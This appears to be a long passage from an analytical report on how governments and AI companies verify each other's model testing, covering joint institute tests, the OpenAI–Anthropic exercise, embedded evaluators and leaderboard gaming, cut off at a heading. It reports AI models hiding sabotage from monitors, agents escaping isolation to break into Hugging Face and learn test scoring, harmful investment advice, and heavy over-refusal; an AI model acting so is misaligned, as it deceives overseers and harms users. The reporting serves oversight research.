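Professional knowledge does not seem to remove the problem. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), in *Diagnosing groups*, gave teams of three physicians two hypothetical cases to diagnose. The teams were more likely to mention information all members shared than information only one member had, and they mentioned it earlier. But the physicians, like the students, had a common goal. Delegates to a shared body may have instructions from home and reasons to withhold facts, which would make pooling information harder. They also have staff, weeks to prepare and written submissions, which participants in a short laboratory discussion lack. The experiments are good evidence that honest groups overlook facts, but they do not show how often delegations do.

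How well a group decides also depends on the kind of question. *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) describes another meta-analysis, covering 72 studies and 4,795 groups, in which groups did better on problems with a correct answer than when they sought a consensus judgment. Whether a model exceeded a limit that members set in advance is closer to a problem with a correct answer, while whether it is safe enough to release is largely a judgment.

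Several remedies have experimental support. In one study that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups solved the problem when they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they shared preferences first. In other experiments, groups made better decisions when they had to rank every option, when members were told who knew what, or when one member really disagreed. Making groups more accountable to an outside audience did not help, which is discouraging for delegations that answer to governments at home. One calculation suggests that almost half of groups would still fail after exchanging all their facts, because people judge new facts in light of the preference they already have.

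Artificial dissent has a more mixed record. Assigning each member a candidate to defend brought out more unshared facts but did not improve decisions. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that appointing a devil's advocate improved decisions but increased personal conflict.

An AI system can also help run the discussion. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three chose among candidates for a faculty job. In two thirds of the groups, a language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives, without knowing which candidate was best. It raised the share of groups that unanimously chose the right candidate from 32.6% to 56.5%. When it addressed the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about that candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without help, so most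 still went unmentioned. In a shared body, members would also have to trust whoever supplied the system, since its summaries could shape the agenda.

### Rights over the agenda and their costs

The most direct remedy for an item that never reaches the agenda is to let a minority put it there. In the earlier example, any member could then propose strictness 5, which would beat 2. The minority still could not impose its own wishes, because a proposal of 9 would lose. A stronger version would let a member require a test without a vote. But members could use this right to cause delay. If each of the five requests one test, each test takes two weeks and A can run only one at a time, the release waits ten weeks. B might welcome this if it has a competing model. The body could limit the number of requests and ask each member to say beforehand which result would change its vote. It could also require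 a second sponsor, but this would block E when only E has noticed a problem. The experiments show that groups are especially likely to overlook what only one member knows.

Rotating the chair would spread control of the agenda among the members. Suppose that A, B, C, D and E want strictness 9, 6, 5, 4 and 3, and chair the body in that order. Each proposal that passes becomes the standing rule. If members always vote for the closer option, A moves the rule from 2 to 8, B moves it to 6 and C moves it to 5, after which neither D nor E can change it. Rotation works less well for a single decision, such as whether to approve one model, because only the current chair's preferences count. A might wait to submit its model until a friendly member becomes chair. E, which has no specialists, might also have to rely on A's staff to draft the agenda when it chairs the body.

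Choosing tests at random from a list makes it harder for a host to prepare only for the tests it expects, but whoever writes the list still decides what can be drawn. Suppose the body has a list of 20 tests and draws 5 after A has fixed the version of its model. If three of the 20 would reveal a serious problem, the chance of drawing at least one of them is about 60%. If only one would, the chance is 25%, and the body could easily miss the most important test while running several trivial ones. It could avoid this by always running a core set of important tests and drawing the rest at random.

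Fixed notice periods would prevent a Friday release of results for a Monday vote. With thirty days, C's two specialists could read 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts. But the delay can be dangerous if someone discovers that a released model's safeguards have failed. The body could allow emergency restrictions but not emergency approvals. Each restriction would lapse unless members confirmed it after full notice, so that a rival could not use an alarm to block a model indefinitely. Updates during the notice period are harder to handle. If A changes the model on day 25 and the period does not restart, members vote on a version they have not studied, but if every change restarts the period, A has a reason to postpone safety fixes until after the vote.

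## What do governments see of each other's AI tests?

Governments can check much of each other's work when they test models whose weights anyone can download, but far less when one or two of them test an unreleased closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private. The network of government institutes has published three joint tests in enough detail to show what most members did, but there is less evidence about tests of unreleased models.

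### The network and its guidance

Nine countries and the European Union set up the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They gave it its present name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). The government said the change reflected a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

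The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the network's members had agreed that tests should be transparent and in principle repeatable, and that reports should let others reproduce the results. The members had not settled what evaluators should share and what they should withhold. As coordinator, the UK committed to lead the drafting of more detailed guidance, which gives it some influence over the network's agenda.

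The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The document advises outside evaluators in general, not only the network's members. It recommends that they keep full logs of what the model received and produced, and record the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the test code and all settings. It also recommends noting whether the model's safeguards were on, and which settings the evaluators tried and discarded. In the five-member body, C could use such a record to check whether A had picked its pass from five hidden runs. But the guidance does not require members to show each other their logs, so C might never see the record.

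The guidance also covers only part of what members might dispute. It deals with existing automatically graded tests, and leaves out attempts to defeat safeguards, tests of AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks) and studies of how much a model helps people do something. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two members could follow every recommendation, get the same score and still disagree about whether to delay a release.

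As a rule of thumb, the network suggests that evaluators adjust their prompts on 70–80% of the questions and report results only on the rest, so that they do not tune the prompts to the questions used for the score. This can also leave the final score uncertain, because a test with 100 questions may be scored on as few as 20. A model that answers 16 of these correctly scores 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Two institutes that drew different questions could report 70% and 90% for the same model even if neither made a mistake.

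### Why three institutes got different scores

In a pilot in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the first scores were 89.9% for Singapore, 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The scores differed although all three had shown the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes had used the same examples.

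To find the cause, the institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. The differences came from their limits on response length and from how their programs extracted the final answer. For example, a program that takes the last number in a response would mark a correct answer wrong if the model mentioned another number afterwards. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

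The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer. The US reported a score of 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3, mainly because they deliberately ran the test differently. The American institute let the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave basic instructions. If a shared body had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed on the American result and failed on the other two. In a test for dangerous capabilities, where a low score is reassuring, a host that wants approval would have a reason to choose the basic instructions.

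Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had written its reasoning examples in English for every language. The members concluded that working with native speakers might make the testing more balanced.

The mathematics result is good evidence for sharing code and logs as well as scores. If Singapore had been the only institute with access to the model, its 89.9% might well have gone uncorrected. However, the institutes looked for an error only after their scores disagreed, and a mistake common to all three would have produced agreement. The network's guidance has a similar weakness for unreleased models. It recommends comparing early results with the developer's scores or other published ones and investigating large differences, but before release the developer's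 own score may be the only one available.

### Testing in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, in which nine members took part. Singapore led the multilingual part and ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in all ten languages. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Native speakers judged whether the responses were acceptable. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, although on privacy both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

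The institutes also had a third AI model grade the responses. Its grades differed from the human reviewers' in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Most often, the response opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the grading model accepted it because of the warning. A member that saw only the automated grades would therefore have overestimated the safety of those responses.

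Canada's reviewers found a different kind of error in one of the prompts that tested whether a model would help people infringe copyright. The prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, whose copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The reviewers were judging the Cantonese responses in a Canadian setting, where the request was harmless. Someone who did not know Canadian law would not have found this problem even with Singapore's complete logs.

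Vij and colleagues name the two models but do not say which one scored 85.1%. Because the weights and test sets are public, other members can run the test to find out. Larger models are much harder to run. At two bytes per weight, Gemma 2 27B takes up about 54 gigabytes and fits on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes and would need at least eleven such processors. A member can rent access from a cloud company instead, but the network warns that different companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

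### Testing agents

In the third exercise, published in July 2025, Singapore led tests of whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, and the UK led tests of hacking ability. The US did not take part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two agents tested for fraud and leakage passed about 46% and 23% of tasks on average across nine languages. An agent could fail by doing something harmful, but also by refusing a harmless request or, on some tasks, by not using its tools properly. A member that read only the pass rate could therefore easily overestimate how often the agents did something harmful.

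Automated judges were less reliable here than in the previous exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human reviewers in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Small differences in method mattered in the pilot, but not always in the hacking tests. The British, Australian and EU institutes varied several settings in hacking tests of two open-weight models. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, and the choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Members therefore cannot assume that a difference in method explains a difference in results, and may have to rerun a test to find out.

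Outsiders would find the third exercise harder to repeat than the second. Seah and colleagues do not name the models, and one of the two agents tested for fraud and leakage was closed. Even a member that knows which closed model was used can repeat the test only if the developer keeps that version available.

### Who ran the models?

Members did not all have the same role in the joint exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) went through the public reports on all three exercises and recorded what each institute did.

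| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises it led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring instructions. Neither Kenya nor Canada has any recorded runs, and Canada is a rich country, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. Canada may have chosen to specialise in translation and analysis. The reports may also omit some work, and they do not always agree. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*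 (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Japan as a third leader of the agent exercise, while Seah and colleagues credit only Singapore and the UK.

Members that ran the models could test an objection more easily. France noticed that the automated judge's instructions included working out what kind of task the agent had faced, which the organisers already knew. It wrote a simpler version and tried it on a full run of the benchmark, using a model on its own computers. Kenya also had good reason to examine the judges, because Kiswahili was among the languages in which they were least reliable, but there is no record of it running them. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise, including its scoring. They also recommend letting participants publish separately and keep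 using the data and tools they helped to build.

With open-weight models, a member that has the staff and computing power can still rerun a test after an exercise ends. But the stakes are also lower, because the models in the pilot and the multilingual tests were already public and members had no release decision to contest.

### Who gets to test unreleased models?

Access to unreleased models began as a voluntary arrangement between developers and a few governments. According to The Logic, eight major developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to let the British institute check their models before launch, but the institute then struggled to get access. In August 2024, the American institute announced an understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published a report.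 The other members could read the report and prompt the model after its release. They had no comparable way to examine the pre-release version or to object before the launch.

It is hard to establish how far such access extends in 2026, because neither the network's guidance nor its 2026 announcements identify which members have tested unreleased models. The known agreements suggest that it matters where developers are based. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) notes that the American and British institutes are both in jurisdictions with frontier AI companies. Canada's institute has signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian developer, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. A member with no leading developer at home, such as Kenya, probably has less bargaining power.

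Agreements between governments only partly make up for this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes a 2024 arrangement in which the UK and US promised to exchange staff and build a common approach to testing. Their planned joint test under the arrangement was to use a publicly accessible model. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* provides for secondments and shared computing power. More computing power would help Canada test Llama, but Canada would also need the developer's permission to test a closed model before release.

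The detailed terms on which developers grant early access are mostly not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the British institute, for example, may show Canada or Kenya its results on an unreleased model. The network's own documents do not require it to share those results.

### Should institutes share more?

Thurnherr argues that the American and British institutes would benefit from sharing some categories of information with the network, withholding others and deciding on the rest case by case. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) similarly proposes dividing information by audience. The public would get enough to understand a result, trusted bodies could receive more sensitive material under controls, and developers may need full details of any weakness to fix it. The Canadian institute lists the network's members among the bodies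 that could securely receive even methods for defeating a model's safeguards. The network has not adopted this member's proposal as a rule.

Security is a serious reason to restrict sharing. Suppose each institute has a 1% chance per year of leaking a given secret, independently of the others. If two institutes hold the secret, the chance of a leak is about 2% a year, but if all ten do, it is almost 10%. Developers also submit models voluntarily, and a company willing to let one institute test its model may refuse if nine other governments will see the results. Wider sharing could then leave every member with less information.

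Shared results could spare developers repeated tests and give members comparable evidence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that AI companies would prefer some harmonisation between institutes. However, repeated tests can also catch errors, as they did with Singapore's score in the pilot. If one institute tested each model and the other nine relied on its report, they would save time but lose that protection. A second institute could instead rerun part of the test, with each institute able to see the other's logs.

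The strength of the security argument also depends on what an institute would share. Sharing a prompt that defeats safeguards is much more dangerous than telling ten governments that a test took place, which version it covered, how many runs it included and what the overall result was. Sharing those facts would prevent some of the concealment that uncertainty about testing makes possible. Developers may still object for commercial reasons, since disclosure could embarrass them over a poor result or reveal an unannounced product. An institute could avoid revealing a product early by delaying disclosure until its release, but by then the other members could no longer influence the decision to release it.

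The Canadian institute uses "selective disclosure" to mean withholding hazardous details, though elsewhere the term means leaving out unfavourable evidence. Withholding details for a legitimate reason can also hide unfavourable evidence. Kenya, for example, could not easily check whether logs that the British institute withheld as too dangerous also contained the worst results. The Canadian institute recommends that evaluators who withhold a dataset describe how they built and validated it, and perhaps supply artificial examples. That would help Kenya judge the quality of the test, but it would still need someone it trusts to read the withheld logs to learn whether the result was accurate.

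## What do AI companies let each other check?

OpenAI and Anthropic have let each other test models that were already on sale, and both now choose outside evaluators to examine unreleased ones. A rival learns only what those evaluators publish, and the examined company can often remove confidential details first. Unlike the government institutes, the companies compete for customers, so each has reason to look hard for faults in a competitor's model and to keep competitors away from its own.

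### The test between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies used the public interfaces for software developers, and each relaxed some of its external safety filters so that they would not interfere with the other's tests. Each company was therefore in much the same position as B in the five-member body.

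Anthropic and OpenAI did not have quite equal access to each other's models. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic could not use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning, the text that some models write before they answer. OpenAI could read at least some of Claude's reasoning. In one case, Claude Opus 4 recognised a trick, reasoned that it should not reveal a password and then revealed it anyway. The answer alone would have shown that the model failed, but not that it had noticed the trick.

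Anthropic used an AI agent built on Claude to hold thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. In one scenario, GPT-4.1 recommended risky, high-fee investments for a 68-year-old retired widow so that her advisers could earn more. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to bypass their safety training. They also refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of whether they invent facts.

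Neither company knew the other's models as well as its own, and this affected the results. Anthropic had built its test program for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all transcripts. In a separate test of whether models can hide sabotage from a monitor, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their own set-up, which did not keep the models' hidden reasoning from one step to the next. For one of OpenAI's tests, its testers had developed the prompts by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models and then reused them on Claude, which may have different weaknesses. Both companies warned against exact comparisons.

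The favourable findings are probably the most persuasive, because Anthropic had a commercial reason to conclude that o3 was worse than Claude and concluded the opposite. Its criticisms of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 need more checking, particularly because a Claude model did the scoring, although it rarely had information showing which company's model it was scoring.

Each company chose its own tests and published its own report. They exchanged results before publishing to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings. But the exercise covered only released models, so neither company had a release decision to contest. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the reports came out.

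This access also depends on good relations. Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in the same month the reports appeared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. OpenAI had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service by letting programmers use Claude while building new GPT models. Anthropic expected such coordinated exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing because they take a lot of organising. It thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would be easier to extend to other developers.

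In September 2026, Elon Musk called for leading American and Chinese developers to test each other's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). A rival could then raise an objection before the model launched. But it would also see an unreleased product and could delay the launch by reporting a fault, so companies would have more to lose than they did in 2025.

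Companies can share warnings with each other more easily than they can share models. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities in AI systems, threats to them and capabilities that could cause serious harm. If one member finds a way around a common type of safeguard, the others can fix the same weakness. But the company that finds a problem has to report it first, so the agreement does little to help a member that suspects a rival of withholding information.

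### The planned standards authority

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, could give rivals more information about each other. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called in July 2026 for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need leading experts and a lot of computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two companies. By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that the authority had launched, and most of what is known about it comes from press reports of the plan.

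According to Stan, the authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Whether it should also run tests is still an open question, and the answer would greatly affect what the companies could check. If the authority had its own testers, Google could learn about an OpenAI model from people who work for neither company. If it only wrote standards, OpenAI could test its own model and report a score, and Google, like C, would have only the report. Certified auditors could fill the gap, but their findings would be less convincing if OpenAI chose and paid them.

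The comparison with FINRA also has limits. US law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves most of its rules. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but Stan reports that a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Nobody has said publicly how the authority would enforce its standards. If membership is voluntary, a company that dislikes a finding could leave.

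Other developers worry about being left out. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but objects to a few companies deciding who writes them and who takes part. It is still unclear which other developers could join. If the three founders adopted a test that cost $20 million per model, Google could easily afford it, but a small competitor might not be able to. The founders might also agree on a test that all three could easily pass.

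After leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, David Robinson, who recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, called such self-policing "no substitute for hard law", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). He pointed out that only weeks now separate one generation of models from the next.

### Evaluators inside the companies

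An outside evaluator could check a company's claims without showing the company's secrets to a competitor. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside teams "employee-like access" to verify that the companies follow their safety practices and commitments. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Such access could reveal problems that tests of a finished model miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Apollo, which tests AI models for signs of deception, argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while only the company's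 staff are using it. Some risks depend on how well the company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by prompting them.

The companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic's first was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, while non-profits in the pilots under discussion would use their own money. Accenture has a separate partnership with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

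In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses their products without paying for all the computing power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's disclosure that this and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of the METR staff involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Such ties are hard to avoid because the field has only a few dozen evaluation organisations, and people with the right expertise have often worked together.

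*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, the four organizations may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). They can also talk to the researchers responsible. The table compares four of the arrangements at the two companies.

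| Evaluator and host | What it examines | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | The results of its risk assessments |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error | Findings subject to OpenAI's usual removal of confidential information |
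| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. For example, METR can set its own priorities, but only within the selected training run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. Even if METR did excellent work, it could miss the most worrying behaviour if that appeared in a different run.

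Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI shows how an evaluator can make safety claims easier to contest. It will examine four claims that could turn out to be false: that training did not encourage models to subvert the company's controls, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends basing such assessments on trying to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Outsiders can learn more from this than from a general statement that an evaluator found the company's practices satisfactory.

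Access is much less useful if the evaluator has too little time to use it. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its public release. SecureBio got four and had to reduce the scope of its work. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

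### Who can stop publication?

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. But on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to people with knowledge of the talks quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*. Three days later, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position towards some evaluators. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It kept the right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models operate.

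OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But to judge a risk, readers may need information that a company regards as a trade secret. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

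Information from employees is harder to publish. Apollo may use what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, and the records do not show whether this is true. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the assessment, but not what the engineer said. Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October 2026, three OpenAI researchers said that the company had dismissed them. They complained that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work.

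As far as the published terms show, rivals see the same reports as everyone else. The companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. They have discussed measures such as having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. METR still had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI by November, so it could apply the same standard to each. Its confidentiality obligations would presumably prevent it from telling either company what it had learned at the other.

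### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, carried out with the non-profit Redwood Research, shows how these limits work in practice. The break-in involved AI agents that had been taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. METR's August 2026 report found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

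The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, so keeping to the original plan would have meant basing their conclusions on an incomplete record. A member like E, with no specialists, might not have noticed the gaps. Even the fuller set does not prove that OpenAI had handed over everything relevant. The investigators could describe what the agents did in the records they received, but they had to infer the motive.

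OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their decisions about drafting, editing and redacting, though readers can't tell how much. A company can therefore influence a report without any right to veto it, because the evaluators want that company and others to cooperate next time.

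### Why a coordinated slowdown depends on these checks

Amodei's essay treats embedded evaluators as the first step towards companies coordinating the pace of AI progress. A company that slows down while its rivals carry on may lose customers and investors, so it needs to know whether they are slowing down too. Suppose companies X and Y agree not to start any training run above a certain size for six months. If Y broke the agreement, X could not find out by testing Y's public models, because the new model would still be in Y's data centres.

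An evaluator inside Y might notice, but would need to be free to report it. Anthropic says it cannot publish some information, such as computing and training information, because it is commercially sensitive. An agreement on the size of training runs would depend on this information.

Suppose X thinks there is a 20% chance that Y is breaking the agreement, and that Y's evaluator would discover a breach 80% of the time. If the evaluator can publish freely, a report that mentions no breach should lower X's suspicion to about 5%. If redactions mean that only 30% of breaches would show up in the published report, the same report should lower it only to about 15%. X may decide that a 15% risk is too high to justify holding back its own model. Knowing that Y redacted the report would help X only if companies that kept the agreement seldom needed to redact anything.

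The evaluator could avoid much of this problem by publishing only whether Y stayed below the limit, not the figures. X would then have to trust the evaluator, which is difficult if Y chose and pays it. X and Y could instead jointly appoint one evaluator and give it the same access to both companies, unless a rule barred evaluators from working at two companies at once.

### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

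The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 findings in these reports, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. The study classed 179 of these as significant risks. For 154 of the 179 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

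Companies may have addressed some of the 86% of significant risks for which the study counted no response, because it counted a response only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. After the mutual test of 2025, for instance, Anthropic reported that its next model showed significant progress on misuse, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was better on both misuse and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. Neither company credited these improvements to a particular finding by the other, so the study might not have counted them.

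The study is stronger evidence that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company has acted. This would be a serious problem in a shared body. If C reported a weakness in A's model and A fixed it without telling anyone, C would not know whether to drop the objection or press it, and could not check whether the fix worked.

Better access for evaluators would not solve this by itself. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other measures. She would make fixing deficiencies mandatory, set up channels for telling affected outsiders about failed safety checks and clearly assign responsibilities. The Belfer Center study reaches a similar conclusion after comparing AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal procedures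 for companies to respond to findings and for others to verify the fixes.

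## What happens when access to a shared benchmark is unequal?

A developer with more access to a shared benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems, can raise its score without building a better model. Its competitors may be unable to tell how much of its lead comes from that access. Benchmarks offer unusually good evidence about unequal information because many competitors depend on one test, and researchers can sometimes measure how many attempts and how much data each competitor gets.

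Most benchmarks measure capability or user preference, not safety. In the three cases below, Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, and MLPerf measures computing speed. Developers face similar temptations in safety testing, since one that needs a pass also gains from extra attempts and from seeing the questions early. But a wrong ranking mostly misleads customers and investors, while a wrong safety result could lead a shared body to approve a dangerous model.

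### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena started in 2023 as a university project. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, β. The chance that model 1 beats model 2 is then 1/(1 + e^(β₂ − β₁)). On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers, rather than how well the model performs in long tasks with real consequences.

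*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models to users less often than closed models.

Developers could test unreleased models on the site under false names. The operators gave developers the scores without publishing them, so a developer could enter several variants of a model and release only the best. To find out who did this, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found one from the start-up Reka and none from academic labs. Models sometimes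 misidentify their makers, so a few of these attributions may be wrong. The count may also be too low for companies that had no big launch in those months.

The best of several variants can score higher through luck or because it is better. To see how much luck could matter, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling the operators. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for only 10 variants.

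### Who got the data, and what it was worth

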